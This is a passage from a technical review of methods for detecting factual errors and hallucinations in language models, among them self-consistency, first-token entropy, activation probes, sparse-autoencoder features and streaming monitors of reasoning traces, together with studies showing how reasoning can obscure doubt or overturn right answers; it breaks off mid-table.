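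A common way to check an answer is *self-consistency*, in which the model answers a question several times and the majority answer is kept. The level of agreement is used to measure confidence. Like semantic entropy, this measure misses errors that the model repeats nearly every time, as it may when it makes the same mistake early in each attempt. If a model gives the same wrong answer with probability 0.98, all 15 of 15 attempts will give that answer about 74% of the time.

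Token uncertainty could in principle catch some of these errors, because a single trace may contain uncertain tokens even if every trace ends with the same answer. Thoria and colleagues tested this with 15 answers per question from three models on GPQA-Diamond. Agreement among the answers predicted errors far better than token uncertainty did, with a PR-AUC of about 0.78 against 0.42. Adding token uncertainty to agreement raised PR-AUC by 0.026 to 0.045, gains that could be due to chance. The gain was smallest for Gemma 4 31B, the only one of the three models they had classified as committed failure, although their theory suggests it should benefit most.

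Token uncertainty was more useful for saving computation. For Gemma 4 31B, the researchers could skip the extra samples on the 30% of questions where the first trace had the lowest token uncertainty. None of the 20 questions with a wrong majority answer were in that group.

### Commitment in a short factual answer

Commitment is easier to locate when a model answers a factual question without a reasoning trace, because the first token of the answer often determines the rest. Yeom, Sok and colleagues (*Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, 2026) studied this first token in Qwen and Llama models on TriviaQA and NQ-Open. They added up the probabilities of all tokens that could begin an accepted form of the right answer.

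In one example, the right answer was Saint Basil's Cathedral. Its possible first tokens, "Saint", "St" and "C" (for "Cathedral"), had probabilities of 0.244, 0.115 and 0.131, a total of 0.490. "Mos", the start of a wrong answer, had a probability of 0.312, but the model began with it because it was set to write the single most likely token.

In models tuned to follow instructions, 16–47% of wrong answers came when the first tokens that fit the right answer had a total probability of at least 0.2. This share rose with model size in both families. These errors aren't all clear retrieval failures, because about 80% of them began with a token that fit the right answer and then went wrong. If the right answer is Adam Smith and the model writes "Adam Levine", a high probability for "Adam" may have reflected "Levine" rather than "Smith". The clearer cases, in which the model chose a first token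 that did not fit the right answer, made up only 3–10% of all wrong answers. Even in these cases, a probability of 0.2 could reflect a guess among a few plausible options, so it doesn't show that the model had stored the fact.

Splitting the right answer's probability across spellings also explains few of the errors in large models. When Yeom and colleagues pooled equivalent tokens before choosing one, they corrected only about 2% of the clearer cases in the two largest instruction-tuned models. Usually a single wrong token was more probable than every form of the right answer combined. In these cases, larger tuned models tend to give the wrong token a higher probability. Its average rose from 0.31 in the smallest tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, but stayed near 0.30 in most models without instruction tuning.

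That confidence limits what token probabilities can detect. The total probability of the right answer cannot serve as a warning signal, because calculating it requires knowing the answer. The probability of the tokens the model actually wrote predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.71–0.83 in the tuned models, and the two largest had the lowest scores.

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested whether entropy at the first meaningful token of a model's answer can detect errors without access to the right answer. In three models with seven or eight billion parameters, its AUROC averaged 0.820 across TriviaQA and PopQA, which covers both famous and obscure subjects. Agreement in meaning among sampled answers scored 0.793 and required ten extra answers, while the model's stated confidence scored 0.700. Entropy's lead over agreement was statistically significant in only three of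 the six combinations of model and dataset. Gabriel and Wang did not compare attempts at the same question, and the higher average on PopQA (0.875 against 0.764 on TriviaQA) may partly reflect how easily the signal separates famous subjects from obscure ones. They also warn that the signal will miss errors the model makes confidently.

The signal may fade as soon as the model has written the first wrong token. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, examined passages in which older Llama and Mistral models had made unsupported claims. Entropy distinguished the first token of such a claim from supported text with an AUROC of nearly 0.8, but for later tokens the AUROC was slightly above 0.5. Once a model has written "Adam Lev", the rest of the name is almost certain, whether or not that is the right person. The first-token result varied widely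 between responses. The models also worked from supplied documents, so these errors were departures from a source and not failures of memory. Sok and colleagues found that the first token of the right answer can correct many errors, which is more direct evidence that this token matters in recall.

These results suggest that uncertainty in a reasoning trace is best measured at the first token of each new candidate answer. By the time the model writes its final answer, it may just be copying a name from the trace with high probability, which would leave little sign of any earlier uncertainty. Averaging token probabilities over the whole trace could also hide one uncertain token among hundreds of predictable ones.

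A warning at the first token of a candidate answer could still come in time, because the model calculates the probabilities before it writes the token. A system could pause there and run a search. But it would have to detect that a candidate answer was about to begin, and entropy alone is a poor way to do that. When Yeom and colleagues had a model answer 500 questions in full sentences, the token with the highest entropy was the start of the answer in only 20% of cases.

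## Internal activations before and during reasoning

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called *activations*, which it revises layer by layer before computing probabilities for the next token. Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, has 28 layers, with 2,048 activations per token at each layer. These activations might contain signs of a coming error that don't appear in the model's wording or token probabilities. They exist as soon as the model has read the question, so a warning based on them could come before any reasoning.

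### How a linear probe works

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

$$P(\text{error}\mid h)=\sigma(w\cdot h+b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

Here *h* is the list of activations, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant. Suppose there are only two activations, with weights 2 and −1, and *b* is −0.5. Activations of 1 and 0.5 give a total of 1 and an error probability of 0.73. Activations of 0.2 and 1 give a total of −1.1 and an error probability of 0.25.

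To train the probe, researchers record activations from many attempts and label each attempt *y* = 1 if it was wrong and *y* = 0 if it was right. They then choose the weights that minimise

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\bigl[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\bigr]+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2,$$

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the predicted error probability. For a wrong attempt, a prediction of 0.9 adds about 0.11 to the sum, while a prediction of 0.1 adds 2.30. The last term penalises large weights. Without it, a probe with thousands of weights could fit a hundred training examples by coincidence, which is also why researchers have to test it on new questions.

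Activations also describe the question, so the difficulty confound applies to probes too.

### Recognising a name

In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) tested how well a probe can predict a model's accuracy on a subject before the model receives a question. They gave six older models the words "This document describes" followed by a name, and took the activations at the last token of the name, about three quarters of the way through the layers. From these, their probe, KEEN, predicted what share of questions about that subject the model would answer correctly. Pythia 12B, for example, correctly answered 8 of 12 questions (67%) about George Washington.

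On subjects that were not in the training data, KEEN's predictions had a correlation of 0.58–0.68 with the models' accuracy, compared with 0.25–0.32 for Wikipedia page views. Raw page views are a weak baseline because a few pages get most of the traffic, but KEEN also did better than a measure based on their logarithm. The activations therefore contain information about the model's knowledge that popularity doesn't capture. But KEEN gives only one score per subject, so it can't predict which facts about George Washington, such as his father's name or his religion, the model will recall correctly.

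Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for individual features that mark familiar names. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a list of activations as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set. They studied Google's Gemma 2 models and counted a player, film, city or song as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Some features were active almost only for known names, and others almost only for unknown ones. "12 Angry Men" activated a feature for known names, while the invented title "20 Angry Men" activated one for unknown names.

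The researchers then added a feature's direction to the activations, as Cheng and colleagues later did with their confidence direction. Adding the "unknown" direction made the smaller model refuse almost every question about unknown names, and even a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction made it invent facts about a non-existent player, Wilson Brown, whom it otherwise declined to discuss. The "unknown" direction also weakened the components that normally carry facts about a name to the end of the prompt, so recognition seems to affect recall as well as refusal. However, the intervention was large, at about twice the usual size of the activations.

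According to Kazei's *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic confirmed in 2025 that such features also suppress refusals in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In Anthropic's account, refusal is the default and recognising a name switches it off. The researchers suggested that many invented answers come from this circuit misfiring when the model recognises a name but doesn't have the fact.

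A model may recognise the band Love and Money and still be unable to name its bassist, either because it never stored the name or because it can't retrieve it. In both cases, the "known" feature would be active just before recall failed, so recognition is of limited use as a warning signal.

Ferrando and colleagues found another feature, in a chat version of Gemma, that was more active before wrong answers than before right ones. It predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.732 on questions the model did not refuse. They didn't control for question difficulty.

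### Predicting errors before the first token

Later probes read the activations at the end of the whole question. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on trivia questions, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The probes also predicted errors on other knowledge datasets and outperformed the models' stated confidence. This counts against a strong reading of Podolak and Verma's claim that a model has no confidence to read out until it has explored possible answers in writing.

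Kazei asked how much of this success comes from the question's wording. The study used three small models with reasoning turned off and compared each probe with the best of four simple classifiers given only the question and labels such as its subject area. The study's new benchmark, ConfabQA, has 784 questions, including obscure ones whose answers were probably in the training data.

On ConfabQA, the probe was better at predicting whether the model would refuse than whether it would be right. Among questions that ended in a refusal or a wrong answer, it beat the best question-based classifier by 7.4 percentage points of accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B and 16.3 for Gemma 2 2B. At telling right answers from the rest, it led by only 2.4 points for Qwen, which is within the noise. On the obscure questions, it did 2.5 points worse than the classifier.

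Llama 3.2 3B was an exception. On balanced samples from PopQA and TriviaQA, its probe beat the best question-based classifier by 21–25 points at predicting right answers. The probe also kept about 81% of its margin over simple guessing when Kazei moved it to a different dataset, while the probes for the other two models transferred poorly. This may be because Llama's developers trained the model to refuse questions it had been answering confidently but wrongly. The published accounts of the other two models describe no such training.

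Kazei also pushed Qwen's activations along the refusal direction. Most wrong answers then began like refusals, but only about a third ended as refusals. Forcing the model to start with the same words had the same effect. Pushing the activations the opposite way turned most refusals into wrong answers and left right answers unchanged. The direction seems to control how the model starts its reply but to have little effect on whether it can recall the fact.

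Other results suggest that probes may be less reliable on new kinds of question. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), models had to write conclusions from premises. On data unlike the training data, a classifier that used four measures of difficulty, such as the number of premises, beat every probe that read activations from before the answer. The study also found that crude keyword grading could create an apparent internal signal, because the grades partly depended on what the answer looked like. *HalluSAE* (2026), a detector based on sparse features, scored 0.929 on familiar data and 0.804 on unfamiliar data.

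Probes that read activations before the model generates its first token also can't detect when a particular recall attempt is going wrong, because every attempt at a question starts from the same prompt and gets the same score.

### Right answers the model does not give

An earlier study by Gekhman and colleagues, *Inside-Out* (2025), tested whether models hold right answers internally that they fail to write. As Sok and colleagues describe it, the study measured knowledge by how often a model scores a right answer above a wrong one. For a question with a set *R* of right answers and a set *W* of wrong ones, this is

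$$K=\frac{1}{|R|\,|W|}\sum_{a\in R}\sum_{b\in W}\mathbf{1}\bigl[S(a)>S(b)\bigr],$$

where *S* is the score and **1** equals 1 when the comparison holds and 0 otherwise. If the right year is 1932 and the scores for 1932, 1931 and 1934 are 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3, the right answer wins one comparison out of two and *K* is 0.5.

*Inside-Out* found that models can hold more factual knowledge internally than they express. In some cases, a model ranked the right answer first but failed to produce it even after extensive sampling. These cases are among the clearest examples of retrieval failure. But recognising an answer is easier than recalling it, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that a little more reasoning would have produced the answer. The method also can't identify the right answer unless it is among the candidates supplied for scoring.

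Sok and colleagues found a similar gap without reading activations. When given the first token of a right answer, models continued it more confidently than an equally probable wrong first token of the same type, even when the right token was not among their top choices. Trying different first characters without knowing the answer helped little, because the models still ranked their own wrong start higher. Access to the answer also seems to be a matter of degree, since supplying the first token corrected about two thirds of errors when that token had ranked second to fifth, but less than a third when it had ranked below the top thousand.

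Information can also become available too late in the computation. *Before the Word* (2026) describes work by Biran and colleagues (2024) on questions with an unstated intermediate step. Models identified the intermediate name in early layers but completed the second step only in late ones. Copying activations from a later layer into an earlier one corrected up to 66% of wrong answers.

### An error signal in mathematical reasoning

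Once the model starts to reason, its activations can differ between attempts at the same question. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on 100 competition mathematics problems and tested it on others. The table gives the main results for Qwen2.5-3B.

| Signal | Test problems | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe at the end of the trace | 200 | 0.953 |
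| Agreement among five attempts | 200 | 0.823 |
| Probability of the written tokens | 200 | 0.676 |
| Stated confidence | 200 | 0.674 |
| Probe at the end of the trace | 89 | 0.800 |
| Probe after the first step | 89 | 0.787 |

The highest figure, 0.953, comes from the last token of the finished trace, so it measures error detection rather than early warning. The first-step figure is more relevant, but its 95% confidence interval is wide (0.634 to 0.840). The two figures come from different sets of problems, but on the 89 problems with both measurements, the probe did almost as well after one step as at the end.

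A classifier that counted words in the first step had an AUROC of only 0.590, and Yuan and colleagues concluded that the activations contain a warning that doesn't appear in the text. The model also reported high confidence after wrong traces, averaging 4.55 out of 5, compared with 4.87 after right ones. But the word-counting classifier used only the text of the step, while the activations also contain information about the problem, so question difficulty may explain some of the gap between the classifiers. The paper gives the sample size for this comparison as 200, although the probe's figure comes from the 89, so the two classifiers may not have been tested on the same data.

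To control for problem difficulty, Yuan and colleagues sampled five attempts at each of 50 problems and compared right and wrong attempts at the same problems. Only 13–24 problems per model had both. In Qwen2.5-3B, the average error score was 0.481 for wrong attempts and 0.278 for right ones. In Qwen2.5-14B, the averages were much closer, at 0.502 for wrong attempts and 0.454 for right ones. In a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the only one trained to reason, right attempts had the higher average, but the difference could have been due to chance.

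The researchers then tried to use the signal to correct errors, in four ways:

- They removed the probe's error direction from the activations as the model wrote. Accuracy rose by four percentage points at most, and the strongest setting lowered it by six in the smaller of two models.
- They sampled 12 attempts from Qwen2.5-3B and kept the one with the lowest error score. This gave 62% accuracy, compared with 56% for a random choice and 75% for a majority vote. At least one attempt was right on 88% of problems.
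- They had the model revise its answers. Revising every answer lowered accuracy by three points. Revising only the answers that were actually wrong raised it by one point.
- They mixed activations from a right attempt into a wrong one. An equal mix lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the selected problems from 65% to zero.

Yuan and colleagues concluded that the signal indicates errors but doesn't cause them. Subtracting the error direction raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 33% to 47% on the problems chosen for the fourth test, which doesn't quite fit their conclusion. But there were probably few of these problems, so the gain may be noise.

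The second test is the most informative about warning signals because it compares attempts at the same problem. A probe with an AUROC of 0.95 across problems was only slightly better than chance at picking a correct attempt out of 12. Much of its success across problems probably came from detecting which problems the model tends to get wrong.

Activations from a wrong trace can still be useful, despite the failed repairs. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) copied activations from each point in a trace into a new run that had to answer without reasoning. Some of these activations produced the right answer even when the original trace had ended in a wrong one. The researchers combined the successful and unsuccessful activations into a separate direction for each question and applied it before the model answered.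 This raised Llama 3.1 8B's average accuracy on 25 tasks, mostly reasoning, from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% when it reasoned in writing.

That method requires the right answer in advance to sort the activations. A single direction averaged over each task brought no improvement. When the researchers used only the unsuccessful activations, accuracy fell to 9%. The directions may therefore mostly point to particular answers, so they offer no practical way to repair a failed recall.

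### Monitoring a trace as the model writes it

A live warning system needs a score at every step. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained two probes on more than 10,000 reasoning traces from three models. One probe predicted whether the current sentence introduced an error, and the other predicted whether the reasoning so far had gone wrong. Each sentence's representation was a weighted average of its tokens' activations, with the last token weighted about 2.7 times as heavily as the first.

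The sentence probe had an AUROC of 0.87–0.93, depending on the model. The second probe, which judged the reasoning so far, scored about 0.87–0.88 across all steps. At the last step, where it judged the whole trace, it scored 0.727 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.811 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.922 for a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

Early errors were the hardest to catch. With a fixed warning threshold, the sentence probes for Llama caught only about a third of the errors in the first third of a trace, but more than 80% in the last third. Throughout the trace, about three quarters of their warnings were correct. The output of the probe for the reasoning so far rose quickly after an error but fell only after several sentences of correction.

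Lu and colleagues used multi-fact questions from MuSiQue and varied reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. Their main results combine the two, so they don't show how well the method works on factual questions. At the last step, the Llama probe was right about 78% of the time, but about 73% of Llama's answers were wrong, so always predicting an error would have done nearly as well. Another model labelled the errors, guided by whether the final answer was right, so some early labels may reflect the outcome more than the sentence being labelled.

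In *Reasoning Denoiser*, Fang, Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues (2026) do report results on factual questions. They suspected that irrelevant and repeated steps hide the signs of an error. To find these steps, they measured attention, which is how strongly the last token of the answer draws on each earlier part of the trace. They used the steps with the most and least attention to train a small network that groups useful steps together. For a new trace, the method removes the steps that lie far from the others and passes the rest to an existing detector. The table shows AUROCs for Qwen3-8B.

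| Detector | TruthfulQA, full trace | TruthfulQA, filtered | Multi-step facts, full trace | Multi-step facts, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on right and wrong answers | 0.804 | 0.864 | 0.778 | 0.829 |
| Probe trained without such labels | 0.686 | 0.873 | 0.582 | 0.734 |
| Token probabilities | 0.582 | 0.635 | 0.528 | 0.658 |
| Stated confidence | 0.504 | 0.611 | 0.638 | 0.695 |

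Filtering the reasoning steps improved every detector, while removing steps at random made them worse. On these factual questions, activations predicted errors much better than the model's stated confidence did. But the detectors used the finished trace together with the answer, so these scores don't show that errors can be detected before the model answers. The default setup also used only one answer per question, so the detectors may have been picking up on question difficulty.

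In a further test, on mathematics, keeping the latest of several steps with nearly the same content gave better error detection than keeping the earliest. This is discouraging for early detection, because the useful information seems to accumulate towards the end of a trace.

Methods that work on familiar data may also fail elsewhere. In *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, Alvarez and Baheri (2026) looked for the first error by tracking how activations move from step to step. They tested one version that requires knowing which steps are correct and a practical version that doesn't. Both did well on familiar data, including TruthfulQA, but only the first remained stable on new models and datasets. The practical version also processes the whole trace before it produces a result.

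### Difficulty and differences between attempts

The most careful test of an early signal is in Kirin's *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026). Kirin uses "proto-introspection" to mean only that an outside probe can predict something about how the reasoning will end. The study tested Ouro-RLTT, a 2.6-billion-parameter model that runs its layers four times for each token, on synthetic logic problems whose answers were true, false or unknown.

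The probe used the first 48 tokens of traces that had not yet stated an answer. On the first set of questions, it predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for token probabilities. Kirin then wrote 1,164 new questions and also gave the comparison classifier six facts about each question, including proof length. The table shows the results on the second set.

| Information used | AUROC across questions | Right attempt ranked above wrong attempt at the same question |
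|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities and question facts | 0.681 | 52% |
| Activations | 0.683 | 74% |
| Both | 0.734 | 69% |

Across questions, the activations did no better than simple facts about difficulty. Adding the activations to those facts raised the AUROC by 0.053, with a confidence interval that just included zero. But between a correct and an incorrect attempt at the same question, the activations identified the correct one 74% of the time.

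These findings are compatible because, as in the study by Zhou and colleagues, nearly all the pairs used to compute the pooled AUROC come from different questions. Here only 73 of 39,884 pairs (about 0.2%) came from the same question, so raising the within-question figure from 0.52 to 0.74 would raise the pooled AUROC by only about 0.0004 if nothing else changed. Information about a particular attempt can also help rank attempts at different questions of similar difficulty, but it helps little when one question is much harder than the other. A small pooled gain is therefore weak evidence against a signal specific to the attempt.

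Timing may explain part of the 74%. In most pairs, the wrong attempt stated its answer sooner than the right one. Across all 237 available pairs, the probe correctly ranked 76% of those in which the wrong attempt answered first, but only 52% of the rest. It may be detecting that the model is about to answer hastily. The within-question result was inconclusive on arithmetic problems (53%) and in a related model (57%).

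The test also doesn't show that the signal comes before the model commits to an answer. Kirin excluded traces that had already *stated* an answer, but the activations at token 48 also revealed which option was correct, so the model may sometimes have settled on its answer by then.

The visible text contained much the same information. A simple classifier that counted words in the question and the first 48 tokens ranked 75% of the same pairs correctly, and a language model that Kirin trained on the same text ranked 72% correctly. This weakens the conclusion that Yuan and colleagues drew from their own word-counting classifier, since a better text classifier with access to the problem might have closed the gap. The evidence that activations contain information missing from the text is stronger before reasoning starts, when the only text is the question. Even then, the probe had a large advantage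 in predicting right answers in only one of Kazei's three models.

### Can a probe identify the cause of a failed recall?

A probe trained on right and wrong answers isn't trained to distinguish retrieval failure from missing knowledge, because both are labeled wrong. Ferrando and colleagues' "unknown" label for names doesn't separate the two either. They acknowledge that a model might know a name but fail to recall the particular facts they asked about.

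*Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (2024) trained a classifier on activations to sort answers into three groups: right, wrong although the model knew the fact, and wrong because it didn't. In every prompt setting, accuracy was well above the 33% expected by chance, though the paper calls the separation only moderate. *HACK* (2025) found that a probe could distinguish right answers from wrong ones on facts that the model knew, and that it still worked when the prompt setting changed. This is encouraging because the facts that the model got wrong varied between settings.

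These results suggest that activations contain some information about the cause of an error. However, rarity could explain part of the three-way result, since a classifier could identify many cases of missing knowledge from an unfamiliar name. A stricter experiment would compare stored and unstored facts about equally obscure subjects, using a separate test such as WikiProfile's to determine which facts the model has stored. It would also read the activations during reasoning, before the model commits to an answer, which neither study did.

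Calderon and colleagues attribute more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors to recall failures, so a probe that detected only missing knowledge would miss most of that model's errors.

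## When reasoning hides or overrides the warning

A warning signal can be present at one stage and lost by the next. Reasoning can make a wrong answer look certain, or replace a right answer with a wrong one. The final answer can leave out doubts that appear in the trace. Some providers show users only a summary of the trace, which may also omit those doubts.

### Wrong answers that look certain

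*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested whether error detectors still work after a model has reasoned. The study ran four older open models on three sets of factual questions and a news-summary task, with and without prompts that ask for step-by-step reasoning. Across eight detectors, AUROC fell in 440 of the 726 settings with published results, or about 61%. The study had 768 settings in total, but the 42 others, all for the detector based on the model's stated confidence, have no published results.

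The table breaks down the 440 by detector. It also gives the average AUROC across models on two recall benchmarks, calculated from the published results for the plainest prompt ("Think about it step by step").

| What the detector uses | Settings with lower AUROC | TriviaQA, before and after | PopQA, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 42 of 54 | 0.656, 0.613 | 0.698, 0.617 |
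| The model's own check of its answer against samples | 68 of 96 | 0.758, 0.703 | 0.715, 0.658 |
| Contradictions between samples | 56 of 96 | 0.758, 0.678 | 0.627, 0.629 |
| Spread of activations across samples | 48 of 96 | 0.653, 0.646 | 0.636, 0.664 |
| Token probabilities | 64 of 96 | 0.665, 0.646 | 0.669, 0.634 |
| Token probabilities adjusted with activations | 68 of 96 | 0.665, 0.645 | 0.669, 0.633 |
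| Activations for a single answer | 53 of 96 | 0.576, 0.578 | 0.584, 0.610 |
| Attention patterns | 41 of 96 | 0.565, 0.606 | 0.548, 0.633 |

Detectors that ask the model to judge its own answer lost 4 to 8 points on these benchmarks. The researchers describe methods that compare samples as more robust, but the one that looks for contradictions lost 8 points on TriviaQA. The detectors that gained had started close to chance, so the best AUROC still fell on both benchmarks.

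These averages count an answer as right if its text matches the reference. When the researchers compared meanings instead, the losses were less consistent. On TriviaQA, the AUROC of token probabilities fell in 10 of 12 settings with text matching but in only 3 of 12 with meaning comparison.

For example, when asked for Walter Matthau's first film, a model prompted to reason wrote that it was relying on sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia, then gave a wrong answer. Its stated confidence rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Yet the model could sometimes produce the right film, *The Kentuckian*, which appeared in 3 of 15 samples for one detector and 1 of 20 for another.

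Reasoning also changes which errors are left to detect. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, it raised a distilled DeepSeek model's accuracy from 54.6% to 77.4%, while the AUROC of its answer probabilities fell from 0.718 to 0.642. The corrected errors may have been the doubtful ones, leaving mostly errors the model made confidently even without reasoning. Such corrections can't explain much of the loss on TriviaQA, where reasoning raised the smaller Llama model's accuracy by only about two points.

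Reasoning traces can also obscure signals in a model's activations. In *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-8B's answers to TruthfulQA questions, with and without the trace before the answer. Including the trace had mixed effects across layers and sometimes made hallucinations harder to detect.

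They then tried to recover the signal, on the theory that a small disturbance is more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. They added random noise to the activations at the last token of the trace and let the model answer again, six times per question. They used these answers to train a small network that converts the activations at the end of an answer into a new list of numbers, *z*. Its training minimises

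$$L = -\ln\frac{e^{s(z,z^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(z,z^+)/\tau}+\sum_{z^-}e^{s(z,z^-)/\tau}},$$

where *s* is the similarity of two lists, *z*<sup>+</sup> comes from a new answer that agrees with the original, each *z*<sup>−</sup> comes from one that disagrees, and *τ* controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The loss is small when agreeing answers lie close to the original and disagreeing ones lie far away. This step doesn't require knowing which answers are right.

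On TriviaQA, the converted activations raised the AUROC of a probe trained without labels from 0.592 to 0.885. A probe trained with labels improved less, from 0.866 to 0.916, so the trace had not obscured much of the signal it used. On the same test, token probabilities scored only 0.530 and semantic entropy only 0.584. The activations evidently still contained information about errors that these two methods missed. But the activation method uses the finished answer, so it cannot warn of an error before the model answers. The main tests also did not control for question difficulty.

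### Doubt that never reaches the answer

The studies of hedging did not establish whether models express doubts about facts in the trace and then drop them. *FlagEval Findings Report* (BAAI FlagEval Team, 2025) provides some evidence that they do. The team at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence wrote 39 questions about obscure facts, such as how many Premier League goals Jihai Sun scored. Most models answered each question four times. GPT-4.1 mini then judged whether the trace suggested a guess and whether the trace and the answer expressed different levels of certainty. The figures below are percentages of responses.

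| Model | Trace suggests a guess | Certainty differs | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 79.2 | 89.5 | 69.9 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 60.5 | 83.6 | 46.2 | 3.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b, high effort | 57.1 | 67.3 | 56.4 | 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.1 | 21.8 | 16.7 | 14.7 |
| Qwen3-235B, July 2025 version | 6.0 | 17.2 | 34.0 | 2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 5.1 | 14.1 | 25.0 | 1.3 |
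| Gemini 2.5 Pro, summaries only | 1.9 | 2.6 | 18.6 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, summaries only, one attempt | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.3 | 0.0 |

According to the team, the trace usually showed clear doubt, but the answer that followed was definite. This happened so often with the first three models that a user who read only the answers would have missed most of the doubt.

Restoring the doubt would not always have helped. The original Qwen3-235B was right about half the time, but its reasoning and answer differed in certainty in 84% of responses, so at least a third of all its responses had this mismatch even though the answer was right. The opposite problem was more common in the July version. A third of its responses were wrong, but only 17% of all responses had a mismatch, so at least half of its errors came without one.

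The answer itself differs from the trace's conclusion much less often. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a judge model to check for this mismatch in three reasoning models' wrong answers on SimpleQA and TriviaQA. The judge found it in 1.0% to 4.6% of those answers, with the highest rate in a model trained by reinforcement learning alone, without first imitating examples of reasoning. The FlagEval team found similarly low rates, between 0% and 3.2% of all responses to its factual questions.

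In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, a distilled DeepSeek model had to name the founder of the Red Hot Peppers, a jazz band. In its reasoning, the model settled on Freddie Keppard but added that it was "not entirely confident". Its final answer named Fred Hager instead and expressed no doubt. The benchmark lists Keppard as correct, although the band was Jelly Roll Morton's.

### Right answers and refusals that reasoning overturns

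Reasoning sometimes turns a correct direct answer into a wrong one. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* by having Qwen3 models answer each TriviaQA question with and without reasoning. The first two columns of results are percentages of all questions, and the last two are calculated from the published figures.

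| Model size | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right direct answers lost (%) | Share of errors after reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 12.3 | 5.4 | 21.8 | 7.9 |
| 4 billion | 12.2 | 5.8 | 14.7 | 10.8 |
| 8 billion | 11.7 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 17.2 |
| 14 billion | 10.5 | 6.8 | 11.4 | 18.2 |
| 32 billion | 10.2 | 6.3 | 10.2 | 18.0 |

Reasoning helped more often than it hurt at every model size. But in the three largest models, nearly a fifth of the errors made with reasoning were on questions the same model had answered correctly without it.

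Without reasoning, Qwen3 correctly answered "Australia" when asked which country administers Christmas Island. With reasoning on, it confused the island with British territories and answered "the United Kingdom". Wang and colleagues report that such traces often contain phrases such as "But wait" and "Hmm, not sure", so the warning may be visible in the trace even when the model abandons the right answer. But they give no count, and similar phrases may be just as common when reasoning corrects an error.

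Some of these reversals are probably chance. If a model had a 50% probability of answering a question correctly in either mode, it would go from right to wrong a quarter of the time even if reasoning had no effect. The table doesn't distinguish these reversals from ones caused by reasoning. A correct direct answer may also have been a lucky guess, so a reversal isn't necessarily a retrieval failure.

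A disagreement between a model's direct answer and its answer after reasoning could serve as a warning, since a direct answer takes little compute to generate. But the disagreement would not show which answer to keep. When exactly one of Qwen3-8B's two answers was right, the answer after reasoning was the right one 61% of the time.

Wang and colleagues tried to prevent the reversals through training. They started from a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a question and compares each one's reward with the group's average. Normally every answer in the group follows a reasoning trace. They used six answers with reasoning and two without. If *α* is the share with reasoning, and *μ*<sub>T</sub> and *μ*<sub>N</sub> are the average rewards with and without it, then an answer that follows reasoning and earns reward *R* gets a relative score of

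$$R-\bigl[\alpha\mu_T+(1-\alpha)\mu_N\bigr]=(R-\mu_T)+(1-\alpha)(\mu_T-\mu_N).$$

The last term is negative when reasoning does worse than answering directly. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1, and the model is right half the time with reasoning and always right without it. If every answer in the group used reasoning, a right one would score 1 and a wrong one −1. In the mixed group, where *α* is 0.75, right answers with reasoning score 0.75 and wrong ones −1.25. The direct answers also score 0.75, so the training favours them over the average answer with reasoning.

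This training raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy with reasoning on six factual benchmarks from 27.6% to 29.6%, compared with 27.9% for ordinary reinforcement learning on the same questions. In Qwen3-4B, it reduced right-to-wrong reversals on all three benchmarks where the researchers measured them, while ordinary reinforcement learning barely changed them. The new training worked only when the two modes clearly differed on the training questions; with randomly chosen questions, Qwen3-4B's accuracy hardly changed.

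Qwen3-8B gained about 44 right answers on the 1,000 questions of SimpleQA-Verified, but only about 34 on the full SimpleQA benchmark from which those questions come. This difference is hard to explain, and the average gain may be more reliable than the large improvement on SimpleQA-Verified.

Reasoning can also override a refusal. Zhao and colleagues counted right, wrong and declined answers on SimpleQA. The table gives percentages, with the last two columns calculated from the others.

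| Model | Reasoning | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | off | 12.6 | 29.1 | 58.3 | 30 |
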